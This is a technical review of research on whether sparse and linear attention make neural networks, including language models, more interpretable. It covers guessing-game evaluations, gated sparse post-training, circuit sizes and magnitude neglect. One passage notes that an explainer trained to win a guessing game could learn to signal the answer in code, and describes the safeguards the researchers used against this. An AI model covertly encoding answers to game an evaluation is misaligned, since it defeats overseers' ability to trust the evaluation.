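A year earlier, Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had reached a more favourable view of sparse attention using a different test, which treats an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks a few words from it, and a "layperson" who sees only those words has to guess the classifier's label. The score is the share of guesses that match the classifier's label, whether or not that label is right. In most of their tests, the layperson was a simple linear model that ignores word order.

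With the softmax classifier on IMDb, ten random words led to a correct guess 67.3% of the time. This rose to 86.3% with the ten words that had the highest gradient scores, and to 93.1% with the ten that had the most attention. With the sparsemax classifier, the figure was 93.3% for the ten most-attended words and 93.2% for every word with a nonzero weight, about 13 per review. The exact zeros gave a sensible message length without anyone setting it, but they didn't lead to a better choice of words.

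On sentence inference, sparsemax scored 82.9% and softmax 78.7%, but Treviso and Martins caution that scores are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. The softmax and sparsemax models are separate classifiers that make different decisions, and one model's decisions may be easier to guess.

People then played the same game, seeing the chosen words as a shuffled cloud. On 200 film reviews, they guessed correctly 89.25% of the time from the five most-attended words with softmax and 89.0% with sparsemax. When shown all the words with nonzero sparsemax weights, about 13 of them, they were correct 87.75% of the time. The same caution applies to these figures, but they show no benefit from exact zeros.

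Meister and colleagues, in the version of their paper that has an appendix, cite this study as a case where sparsity helped. The two results conflict less than they seem, because a word can help someone guess a decision without having caused it. Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together to win the game. On film reviews, people guessed correctly 96.75% of the time from fewer than three words from each review. This explainer was a separate model from the classifier. An explainer trained to win could also learn to signal the answer in code. Treviso and Martins guarded against this by banning very common words from the messages and hiding the classifier's decision from the explainer for much of its training.

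They argue that sparse attention gives more faithful explanations "by construction", since the mechanism that selects the words is also part of how the classifier decides, but they didn't test this claim separately. It holds for the encoder's vectors, because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. But their text classifiers were also recurrent networks, so the classifier may have used information from words other than the one at a selected position.

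### A task with a known answer

Gradients, deletions and guessing games are indirect checks. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built a task in which the correct focus is known in advance. Each input is a mosaic of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to identify which. The other eight show different things and have no bearing on the label. The training data consists only of mosaics and their labels, with no indication of which photograph matters.

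The model scores each photograph separately, turns the scores into attention weights, and passes the weighted average to a second network that names the class. Pandey and colleagues measured how often the relevant photograph got the highest score, which would happen about 11% of the time by chance. One version of the model averaged the raw images, and another averaged features from the sixth layer of the scoring network. They also tried spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, so a weight is zero only when its score is zero.

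| What the model averages | Attention function | Correct focus (%) | Accuracy (%) | Photographs with weight above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Softmax | 79.8 | 95.0 | 4.2 |
| Raw images | Sparsemax | 91.4 | 95.8 | 1.9 |
| Raw images | Spherical softmax | 91.1 | 95.2 | 2.6 |
| Layer-six features | Softmax | 86.2 | 95.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer-six features | Sparsemax | 85.5 | 94.2 | 2.5 |
| Layer-six features | Spherical softmax | 91.3 | 95.1 | 4.8 |

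With raw images, sparsemax improved the focus by almost twelve percentage points, the best result for exact zeros in any of these studies. A sharper focus may have helped because averaging raw images overlays the photographs, so any weight on an irrelevant one blurs the picture. With layer-six features the gain disappeared, though sparsemax still roughly halved the number of photographs with noticeable weight. On a simpler artificial dataset of points in a plane, sparsemax made almost no difference.

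The results for spherical softmax make it hard to attribute better focus to exact zeros. With layer-six features, it had the best focus of the three functions but spread its weight over as many photographs as ordinary softmax did. Pandey and colleagues also tried keeping softmax and adding a training penalty for spread-out attention. With raw images, the penalty cut the number of photographs with noticeable weight from 4.2 to 3.5 but raised correct focus only from 79.8% to 80.0%.

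They also built small examples in which the model's focus was wrong although every answer was right. In one, the scoring network treated one of the three classes as background. The second network could still identify that class because its presence changed the weighted average. The model's focus was correct only about 67% of the time. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a sharp map points to the right place.

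This benchmark is an easy case for attention because the model encodes and scores each photograph separately, so each weight applies to a vector that represents only one photograph. Text encoders lack this advantage because they mix information across tokens. Even on this benchmark, exact zeros helped in only one of the settings.

### After the small classifiers

These studies date from when researchers mostly tested attention on small classifiers. Apart from Laha and colleagues' translation and summarisation models, none of the models generated text, and Meister and colleagues' transformer had only two heads. Their numbers can't be carried over to a language model with dozens of layers, but the reason for their doubts probably can, since more layers give information from different words more chances to mix before a later head weights it.

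Later work has separated some of the questions that the early studies combined. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tested plausibility alone by comparing attention maps with words that people had highlighted. They trained BiLSTM classifiers with a penalty on spread-out attention. A mild penalty brought the maps closer to the human highlights, but a stronger one made them worse. For the sentences "Two children are laying on a rug with some wooden bricks" (shortened here) and "Two children are on a rug", the strongly penalised model put its attention on "with" in the first and "rug" in the second. Its F1 score on the task also fell, from 0.815 to about 0.793. More mixing in the encoder also made the maps less plausible, and after early trials with BERT-like transformers, the researchers had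 little hope of finding one layer or head whose map people would accept.

In *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers*, Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of dropping tokens from the effect of choosing them well. In their model, which has about half as many parameters as the standard BERT, a small network scores the tokens, and only the top k go through the compute-heavy part. To test the scores, they masked the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, then the lowest 20%, then a random 20%, and compared how far the model's confidence dropped. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the learned ranking passed this test at every k they tried. When they replaced it with random selection and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but the difference in the masking test was no longer significant (p = 0.45).

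So dropping tokens didn't make the scores informative, and a model that kept random tokens did almost as well on the task. The learned ranking isn't always informative either. Arthanari and colleagues built a version that only reweighted tokens, and it passed the masking test with BERT but failed it on the same task with RoBERTa, a closely related model. Dropped tokens can still affect the output in this design, because a part of the model that uses less compute processes the whole text and passes information back to the part that uses more.

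*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still credits sparse attention training with making attention patterns interpretable. It lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation. But the recent work on language models makes a different claim from the one Meister and colleagues tested. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) looks for simpler circuits among a model's heads, and doesn't treat a row of weights as a list of the words that mattered.

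## Does sparser attention make a language model's circuits smaller?

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing language models to use as few token pairs as possible. The circuits they then found were smaller than those in the original models, sometimes many times smaller. A circuit here is a small set of attention heads, or of individual links between tokens, that can reproduce a behaviour when everything else is frozen.

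### A gate for every pair of tokens

The method puts an on/off gate on every entry of every attention map. Each gate is random, and its chance of opening depends on the same query and key that the head already uses:

P(gate i is open) = σ(q·kᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns the product into the probability that the gate opens, which is near 1 when the product is large and positive and near 0 when it is large and negative. The head computes its softmax weights over all available tokens as usual, then multiplies each weight by 1 if its gate is open and by 0 if it is closed. The gates add no parameters, so a trained model's parameters can be loaded directly.

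In "Maria lost her", the row for "her" had scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 after division by √d. If the vectors have four entries, √d is 2 and the undivided products are 2, 1 and 0. The gates then open with probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Suppose only the gate for "Maria" opens. The row of weights becomes 0.51, 0 and 0, and the head outputs 5.1 instead of 16.8. The gates don't rescale the remaining weight. Top-k selection with k set to 1 would have rescaled it to 1, and the head would have output 10.

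A yes/no draw has no slope for training to follow, so Draye and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which uses a smooth approximation of the draw to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

### A penalty on open gates, and a limit on the damage

The expected number of open gates in a row is the sum of their probabilities, 2.11 in the example. Training tries to reduce this number, summed over all layers, while keeping the model's language loss at or below a target τ. The language loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The two aims go into one objective:

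(expected number of open gates) + λ · (loss − τ)

During training, the multiplier λ grows if the loss rises above the target, which gives prediction more weight, and shrinks if the loss falls below it, which gives closing gates more weight. Researchers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty strength in advance. When one model's loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered.

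An auxiliary loss term penalises the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the sparse model's. This is output distillation with the original as the teacher, and Draye and colleagues found that it made training more stable. No term in the loss measures how closely the sparse model's attention maps match the original's.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) built the gate and the multiplier in *SPARTAN* for a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The model's tokens stand for objects such as balls and paddles.

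### How few gates stay open

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion. They also applied it to a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in a preliminary test of longer texts. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages, assuming these count only the pairs a left-to-right model can use.

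| Model | Text length in tokens | Original loss | Target loss | Gates open | Open gates per token in each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | not given | not given | about 0.4% | about 16 |

The final losses of GPT-2 and OLMo were within 0.01 of their targets. The targets allow GPT-2 to be about 2% more uncertain about each next token than the original model, and OLMo about 4%. On standard benchmarks, the sparse OLMo scored close to the original.

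Maps with similar percentages of open gates can differ greatly, because the number of available pairs grows with the length of the text. A typical GPT-2 head opens no gates for most tokens, and each token has about ten open gates across the model's 144 heads. An OLMo head opens about one gate per token, and a Llama head opens about sixteen. The three models also differ in size and training, so text length may not be the cause, but a fixed percentage does not guarantee that a row has few enough open gates to read.

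The gates also weakened the bright first column usually seen in language models' attention maps. In the original GPT-2, the share of attention on the first token stayed high through the later layers. In the sparse version, it dropped sharply after the third layer and was close to zero from the sixth onward, probably because a head can now close every gate in a row and no longer has to put unneeded attention on a token where it does no harm.

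### Two-digit addition

In a toy experiment on how the penalty affects attention maps, Draye and colleagues trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers, one standard and one with a penalty on open gates. Each had four layers with one head per layer, and both gave correct sums. In the standard model's maps, information from each digit was spread over many positions, so it is hard to tell from them how the model adds.

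The sparse model's attention maps resemble the addition method taught in school. For 47 + 38, the first-layer position for the answer's last digit attends to 7 and 8, and the position for its first digit attends to 4 and 3. In the second layer, the model uses the carried 1. This second-layer link is absent when there is nothing to carry, as in 42 + 31.

People can recognise the algorithm here because they know how to add, but they can't count on recognising the algorithms behind most of what a language model does. The experiment shows that a sparse solution exists and that training can find it, but it applied the penalty while the model was first learning. GPT-2 and OLMo had already learned dense solutions, which the extra training had to undo.

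### Fewer heads and fewer links

Draye and colleagues looked for circuits in the language models by scoring each head with activation patching. They then kept the highest-scoring heads, froze the rest, and counted how many heads they had to keep to retain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

The copy task gave the model a string of letters ending in S, then the same string without the final S, which the model had to supply. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. In those nine heads' maps, each token attends to a single earlier token at a fixed distance. Most people who study these models would recognise this as the pattern of an induction head, which continues repeated sequences.

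Other tasks included completing "While John and Emma were working at the office, John gave a pen to" with "Emma", and "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a number above 63. OLMo was tested on longer versions of the first task and on filling in an argument's name in the documentation of a Python function. Across these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges (links between two tokens through a head).

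The drop in edges is partly a direct result of the training. Afterward, GPT-2 had on average about 450 times fewer open pairs and OLMo about 230 times fewer, but no circuit shrank by more than a factor of 97, so the circuits made up a larger share of the remaining links.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found something similar after setting most of an image classifier's weights (its parameters, not its attention weights) to zero. The circuits contained roughly three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. They had slightly more nodes, the units a person has to interpret, than before.

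A circuit with 97 times fewer links is still easier to trace link by link, whatever share of the model's total links it contains. But the drop in the number of heads in the circuit is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, because the sparse models have as many heads overall as the originals. Several of the sparse GPT-2's heads were almost entirely inactive on an example prompt, so the penalty seems to have made whole heads inactive as well as making attention maps sparser.

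Zhang also found that further training without pruning changed several measures of interpretability about as much as pruning did, and therefore argues that a sparse model should be compared with a dense one that has had the same extra training. Draye and colleagues instead compared their sparse models' circuits with those of the original models, although the sparse GPT-2 had been trained for 1.2 million more steps. The extra training may not explain the smaller circuits, since it made circuits slightly larger in Zhang's experiments. A drop from 61 heads to 9 is also too large to attribute to extra training without evidence.

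### Which heads carried the information

Patching shows which heads matter but not what information they carry. To find that out, Draye and colleagues used attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Between attention layers, a transformer has layers that process each token separately. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to imitate those layers using features that are each active only on certain kinds of text, such as words about size. The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active on one prompt, and the edges show how strongly one feature influenced another.

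When the two features are at different tokens, that influence has to pass through attention. The early graphs treated the attention maps as fixed and added up the effects of all heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this left out. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the prompt to the answer "Sally", but it didn't show why the model attended to that word.

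Kamath and colleagues found the reason by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. This is possible because the score is a product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of feature contributions. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important pairs linked features that search for names with features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. But the researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to change its answer. Keeping the other heads' attention fixed cut that number by more than half, which suggests that some heads start attending when others stop. These backup heads make circuits in ordinary models large and hard to identify.

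Attention attribution, in the version Draye and colleagues used, measures how much of each edge passes through a given head or token pair:

influence through h = total influence − influence with h frozen

They computed this for ten graphs from the original GPT-2 and the sparse one. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. A closed gate passes nothing on, so they could skip almost all pairs, which cut the time to analyse one graph from several hours to several minutes.

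Draye and colleagues use the example prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model completes with "small". Features related to "large" influence the answer directly, and five heads carry 80% of that influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. All five work in parallel and attend from the last token to "large". The main query-side features behind this attention respond to text in quotation marks, while the main key-side features relate to "large" and to the idea of opposites. The heads seem to turn a representation of largeness into one of smallness as they move it to the last token.

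The account matches what Kamath and colleagues found in a much larger model for the French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est "*. They also tested their account by suppressing the features for "opposite" on the query side, after which the model produced synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand".

Attribution graphs have their own faults, and sparse attention doesn't remove them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder that matched a toy model's behaviour but misrepresented its known multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits. Five heads working in parallel, with a direct edge from "large" to "small", is the kind of shallow circuit that such an error would produce. Draye and colleagues also trained separate transcoders for the original and the sparse GPT-2, so some of the difference between the graphs may come from the transcoders.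 They did not build attribution graphs for OLMo because training the transcoders would have taken too much computation.

### Limits of the result

The texts were short, with 64 tokens (about two sentences) for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. The test with Llama used 8,192 tokens but measured only performance. The sparse model retrieved hidden items about as well as an equally trained dense one (91.9% against 91.8% on one task, 92.2% against 92.5% on the other). It is unknown whether circuits stay small at such lengths, and Draye and colleagues call interpretability at 64,000 tokens or more an open challenge.

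The tasks were also simple, with one right answer or a clear set of right answers, and earlier researchers had already found circuits for them in ordinary models. This makes them suitable for comparing circuit sizes, but the results are weaker evidence about behaviour for which nobody has found a circuit, such as summarising a report.

A search for small circuits can also produce wrong explanations. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) tested a method that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) had used on models whose parameters are mostly zero. The method learns which parts of a model can be deleted while keeping performance on a task. In one case, a head in the full model attended strongly from the last word to a person's name, but in the extracted circuit the same head's attention was uniform, because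 the search had kept only values that were active on names. The circuit therefore worked without the attention pattern that the model had used. The method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task that required "is" after male names and "when" after female ones.

Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects, which gives the search much less freedom to assemble a circuit the model never used. But they froze the remaining heads in two ways, setting their outputs to zero or to their averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. Their 90% threshold also tests only whether the chosen heads are sufficient. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Draye co-wrote, researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary, meaning that removing it damages the behaviour. Gao and colleagues did run that test on their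 weight-sparse models, and performance dropped severely.

The weights in a gated map can also be misread. Closed tokens still count in the softmax denominator, so the weights in a row don't add up to one. They can't be read as shares, and attention rollout can't use the map as it stands. Suppose a GPT-2 head, whose queries and keys have 64 entries, reads 64 tokens, and q·k is 10 for one token and −10 for the other 63. The first gate is almost certainly open and the rest are almost certainly closed. But the softmax divides these scores by √d, which gives 1.25 and −1.25, so the one visible weight is only 0.16. A reader could mistake it for a weak link, although it is the head's only one.

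Finally, the extra training changes the model. For two tasks, Draye and colleagues found that 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the original and the sparse GPT-2. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many heads were on each list, since two random lists of 14 out of 144 would share about 10%, and two random lists of 72 would share half. For single links, the overlap between the sparse maps and the strongest entries in the original's maps was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

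They wanted the model to reorganise its computation, so they don't regard this as a failure. But the nine heads that copy a letter in the sparse GPT-2 explain only that model, so a developer can't find out how an existing model works by sparsifying it. The developer could deploy the sparse model instead, with some loss of quality, and the explanation would then apply to the model in use. Even so, Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

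### Small circuits and important words

Meister and colleagues' negative result from 2021 is compatible with Draye and colleagues' positive result from 2025 because the two studies measured different things. The first tested whether attention weights show which words are important, and the second counted the heads and links needed to reproduce a behaviour. Closing gates reduces the number of links, but the vectors sent over the remaining links can each contain information from many words.

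In the "large" example, the five important heads attend almost exclusively to "large", so a person who read their maps as a list of relevant words would find only that word. But the answer obviously depends on "opposite" too. Some of the features that draw these heads to "large" are about opposites, and they affect the result even though "opposite" has no noticeable weight in the five rows. The circuit is small and informative, but its attention maps would do badly in a test of word importance.

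Draye and colleagues didn't run such a test, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the 2021 finding for language models.

SPARTAN comes closer to the question of inputs. Lei and colleagues knew that one token can influence another by way of a third, so they penalised routes through the whole network instead of open gates in each layer. With A for a layer's table of gates and I for the identity matrix, they compute

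Ā = (A_L + I) · … · (A₂ + I) · (A₁ + I)

Each entry of Ā counts the routes from one token to another. Suppose "lost" draws on "Maria" in the first of two layers, "her" draws on "lost" in the second, and all other gates are closed. No map has a link from "her" to "Maria", but Ā has a 1 there for the route through "lost". An entry of zero means no content could have passed between the two tokens. The language-model version counts gates layer by layer, so indirect routes add nothing extra to the total.

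Lei and colleagues could check their learned graphs in two simulations, where they knew what affected what. They counted the links that would have to be added or removed to correct each graph. In a version of the game Pong, the average was 1.51 for SPARTAN and 6.37 for an ordinary transformer. In a simulation of balls, ladders and cannons, the averages were 1.17 and 6.29. The ordinary transformer did worse even though they chose the cut-off for its attention weights that gave it the best score.

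So sparse attention can identify the inputs that matter, at least when each token starts out as a separate object and the penalty covers indirect routes. The same was true of the mosaic photographs, where the model also encoded each item separately. Text has no known graph of what depends on what, so the equivalent claim is much harder to test for language models.

A circuit can be readable without a sparse attention map. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that closes nested lists in Python code. One head has nearly constant scores, so softmax gives every token about the same weight, and the head calculates the average number of opening brackets so far. Its map looks almost uniform, but the mechanism is easy to state, and Gao and colleagues used it to predict correctly that very long lists would dilute the average and confuse the model. A penalty on open gates would penalize such a head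 among the most heavily, because it needs a gate for every token. Training might then replace a simple mechanism with a more complicated one that uses fewer links. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

### Sparsity for reading and sparsity for speed

Production models use sparse attention to save computation. Draye and colleagues argue that top-k selection won't also make them easier to trace. They write that imposing it on a trained model damages performance, and that k is hard to choose because a small value removes links the model needs while a large one leaves the maps too dense to read. Top-k also gives every query the same number of links. Even with k set to 1, each token would have one link per head, about fourteen times as many as the sparse GPT-2 averages.

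They argue this from the mechanism and did not measure circuits in a top-k model. DeepSeek continued training its model after adding the selector, which weakens their first objection. Their other objections apply fully to that design. A selector that keeps 2,048 tokens would exclude nothing from a 512-token text, the length used for OLMo. On a long text, a row of the attention map can have 2,048 nonzero weights, far too many to trace by hand.

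The two methods also differ in how they limit links. A selector built for speed caps the number of tokens a head may use, but training does not penalize extra links below that cap. The gate penalty applies to every link, so a link survives only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. DeepSeek's heads also share one selection per layer, whereas under the gate penalty each head has its own gates, which can all close when the head has no role in a task.

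The gates save no time, because the model has to calculate every query-key product to decide which gates to open. Draye and colleagues' code for this used a graphics processor slightly less efficiently than the standard fast routine for full attention.

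## Why are linear attention maps flatter than softmax maps?

Linear attention tends to spread each row's weight over more tokens than softmax does. In *MHLA*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of attention rows, which is higher when the weight is spread more evenly. They used 500 random samples and DeiT-T, a small image classifier that treats patches of a picture as tokens. Entropy was much higher with linear attention than with softmax. Most research on this question uses such image classifiers, so it is less certain how well the explanations apply to language models.

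### Magnitude neglect

A query is a vector, so it has a direction and a magnitude. In softmax attention, the direction determines which keys score highest, and the magnitude determines how far apart the scores are. Multiplying a query by c multiplies all its scores by c, which raises the ratio between any two weights to the power of c:

exp(c·sᵢ) / exp(c·sⱼ) = (exp(sᵢ) / exp(sⱼ))^c

In "Maria lost her", the scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give "Maria" 1.65 times as much weight as "lost". If the query is four times as large, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the ratio rises to 7.39. The row changes from 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A head can therefore concentrate its weight by producing a larger query.

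Linear attention divides by a sum in which the query's features appear in every term. If c multiplies those features, it cancels:

c·φ(q)·φ(kᵢ) / Σⱼ c·φ(q)·φ(kⱼ) = φ(q)·φ(kᵢ) / Σⱼ φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)

The feature products 1, 0.5 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, but the row is still 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025) named this effect magnitude neglect in *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention*. In linear layers without the denominator, a larger query scales up the head's whole output but doesn't change the ratios between the tokens' weights.

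The magnitude of a key doesn't cancel. Doubling the key features of "Maria" would change the row to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. But a larger key gets more weight from every query that matches it, so key magnitude can't make the row sharp for one query and flat for another. By contrast, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Norm×Direction*, found that in an image model with softmax attention, rows with larger queries had much lower entropy, while key magnitude had no consistent relationship with entropy.

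### When the cancellation is exact

The magnitude of φ(q) always cancels if the layer divides by the sum. The magnitude of q cancels exactly only if scaling q leaves the direction of φ(q) unchanged. This is true of homogeneous feature maps, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Examples include ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, and squared ReLU.

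A larger query does sharpen the row under 1 + ELU, a common feature map that turns a positive entry x into x + 1 and a negative one into exp(x). A query of (1, 0) has features (2, 1), and a query four times as large has features (5, 1). With the same three key features as before, (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), the row changes from 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22 to 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. However, no query can push the weight on "Maria" above 0.67.

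This limit comes from the keys. When all features are non-negative, a token's weight in any row is a weighted average of its shares of the features. "Maria" has 1 of the 1.5 units of the first feature and none of the second, so its weight can't exceed 0.67. "Lost" has a third of each feature, so its weight is 0.33 for every query.

The limit usually gets lower as the text gets longer. If a thousand other tokens each had 0.1 of the first feature, "Maria" would hold 1/101 of the total, or about 1%. A query could give "Maria" more weight only if it held a larger share of some other feature.

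Softmax rows also flatten in long texts, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) describes this flattening as inevitable. A token that scores 10 points above all the others gets 96% of the weight among a thousand tokens but 2% among a million. A softmax head can counteract this with a larger query. Doubling the query would widen the lead to 20 points and raise the weight among a million tokens to 99.8%.

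### Removing the magnitude from softmax attention

To test whether magnitude neglect matters in practice, Fan and colleagues trained DeiT-T using softmax attention with every query divided by its own magnitude, so that only its direction remained. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 72.2% to 70.0%, close to the 69.8% reached with linear attention. The attention maps also became smoother and resembled those of the linear model.

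However, setting every query's magnitude to 1 both removed the differences in magnitude between queries and limited how far apart any scores could be. A larger shared magnitude might have regained some of the lost accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that softmax needs large enough scores, but not that their scale has to vary from query to query.

*Bridging the Divide* (Han, Pu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar experiment. Setting negative query entries to zero before dividing by the magnitude lowered accuracy from the same 72.2% to 70.6%. This removed more information than Fan and colleagues' experiment did but reduced accuracy less, so differences of half a point between such results probably mean little.

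### Different queries with identical rows

Magnitude neglect is one case of a broader problem that Han and colleagues studied, in which different queries get exactly the same row of the attention map. They proved that softmax attention is injective under mild conditions on the keys, meaning that different queries always get different rows. Linear attention isn't injective for any continuous feature map whose output has as many entries as its input.

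This happens because the division discards the magnitude of φ(q) and keeps only its direction. The space of directions has one dimension fewer than the space of queries, and a continuous function from one space to another with fewer dimensions must map some different points to the same point.

With ReLU, the queries (1, −1) and (4, −7) have features (1, 0) and (4, 0), so they get the same attention row even though they point in different directions. If the layer uses the raw vectors as features, a query and its negative get the same row. A model trained that way reached only 0.2% accuracy.

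A feature map with more outputs than inputs can avoid the problem. For example, adding a constant entry of 1 to a suitable set of features makes it possible to recover the magnitude from the direction. But this doesn't make the rows sharp, because the keys still limit how sharp they can be. Injectivity only guarantees that different queries have different rows, and the differences may be tiny.

Han and colleagues also counted how often trained DeiT-T models gave different queries the same attention row, treating two rows as the same if the distance between them was below 0.001. Almost no image in the ImageNet validation set had any such pairs with softmax attention, while many had more than 32 with linear attention.

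This count is hard to interpret for two reasons. Thirty-two matches would be a tiny fraction of the 19,306 possible pairs among the 197 tokens in each head, and the published bracket has no upper limit. Flat rows also pass the fixed threshold more easily. In a perfectly even row, each of the 197 weights is about 0.005. Changing every weight by 1% moves such a row by only 0.0007, so the two versions would count as identical. Some of the matches may therefore result from flatness rather than from the lost magnitude.

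If two tokens have identical rows in a linear attention map, the map is still accurate, because the head gives both tokens the same mixture of values.

### Repairs that subtract

One way to keep the query's magnitude is to avoid dividing by the sum. Han and colleagues' method, InLine, subtracts the average instead. Writing xᵢ for the feature product φ(q)·φ(kᵢ), x̄ for its average over the N tokens, and wᵢ for the weight:

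InLine: wᵢ = 1/N + (xᵢ − x̄)

Fan and colleagues' method, Magnitude-Aware Linear Attention (MALA), uses a scaling factor and an offset. Its formula can be rearranged to show how it relates to InLine:

MALA: wᵢ = xᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ + (xᵢ − x̄)

InLine starts from equal weights, and MALA starts from the ordinary linear attention weights. Both then add the difference between each token's score and the average score, a difference that grows with the query's magnitude. The weights still add up to 1, but individual weights can be negative or greater than 1.

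| Method | Row for the original query | Row when φ(q), or the softmax query, is four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Ordinary linear | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| InLine | 0.83, 0.33, −0.17 | 2.33, 0.33, −1.67 |
| MALA | 1.17, 0.33, −0.50 | 2.67, 0.33, −2.00 |

With values of 10, 20 and 30, the InLine head outputs −20 for the larger query, which is below all three values. The weights can no longer be read as shares of attention. A negative weight means that the head subtracts a token's value, not that the token counts against the model's answer.

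Fan and colleagues report no negative or zero weights in their image experiments with MALA. Under MALA's formula, this is possible only if all of a query's feature products lie within 1 of each other. Enlarging the query widens the gaps between these products, so a large enough query always produces negative weights unless the products are all equal.

In Swin-T, a larger image classifier, InLine raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.8% with ReLU features, and from 70.2% to 80.0% with features that first pass through a learned layer. Softmax attention scored 81.3%. InLine beat that score, reaching 82.4%, only after Han and colleagues added a separate term that draws on the 3 × 3 block of patches around each token. The model computes this term from the average of the input tokens, so a map made from queries and keys would leave it out.

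MALA scored 83.7% in Swin-T. In a speech recogniser, its word error rate on the harder test set was 5.3%, compared with 6.3% for softmax and 10.2% for ordinary linear attention.

### Repairs that keep the weights non-negative

Meng and colleagues keep the division but make the query's direction depend on its magnitude. They divide the query by its magnitude and raise each entry to a power that grows with the magnitude, up to a maximum. For example, a direction of (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.64, 0.36) when squared and about (0.41, 0.13) at the fourth power. In a larger query, the largest features therefore carry more relative weight. This restored the link between large queries and low entropy.

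The full method also changes how the features handle negative entries. In Swin-T, replacing a fixed power with one that depends on the magnitude raised accuracy only slightly, from 82.5% to 82.9%. Of the comparisons in these studies, this one best isolates the effect of restoring the magnitude, because the fixed power already made the rows sharper.

Zhang and colleagues' method, MHLA, makes rows sharper even though the magnitude of φ(q) still cancels. It divides the tokens into blocks, keeps separate running totals for each block, and mixes those totals differently for each block of queries. The measured entropy was lower than with softmax.

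The mixing proportions are learned in training and are the same for every image. They start out favouring nearby blocks. In DeiT-T, the method reached 75.1% with the starting proportions frozen and 75.8% with them trained, so most of the improvement over ordinary linear attention needed only a fixed preference for nearby patches. A bright area in one of these maps may reflect that preference more than the image's content.

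| Attention in DeiT-T | Accuracy (%) | Does a larger φ(q) sharpen the row? | Can weights be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.2 | Yes, with a larger q | No |
| Ordinary linear | 69.8 | No | No |
| InLine with the local term | 74.5 | Yes | Yes |
| MALA | 75.1 | Yes | Yes |
| MHLA | 75.8 | No | No |

The accuracies come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison, in which the InLine and MALA models have more parameters than the others. The best result came from a method that doesn't correct magnitude neglect, so magnitude neglect can't be the only reason linear attention is less accurate.

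### Softmax over heads

Softmax Linear Attention, proposed by Xu and colleagues in February 2026, applies softmax across heads instead of tokens. Each head has two gates, and each type of gate sums to one across the heads. One gate depends on the current token and sets how much the model reads from that head. The other depends on the token being stored and sets how strongly that token contributes to the head's running total. Larger gate scores concentrate the model on fewer heads, which restores a form of sensitivity to magnitude with little overhead.

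Within one head, the reading gate multiplies the whole row by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratio between "Maria" and "lost". The storing gate can change that ratio, but only in the same way for every later query. The method therefore sharpens the choice among heads, but a larger query still doesn't sharpen one head's map. The main experiments used only four heads per layer.

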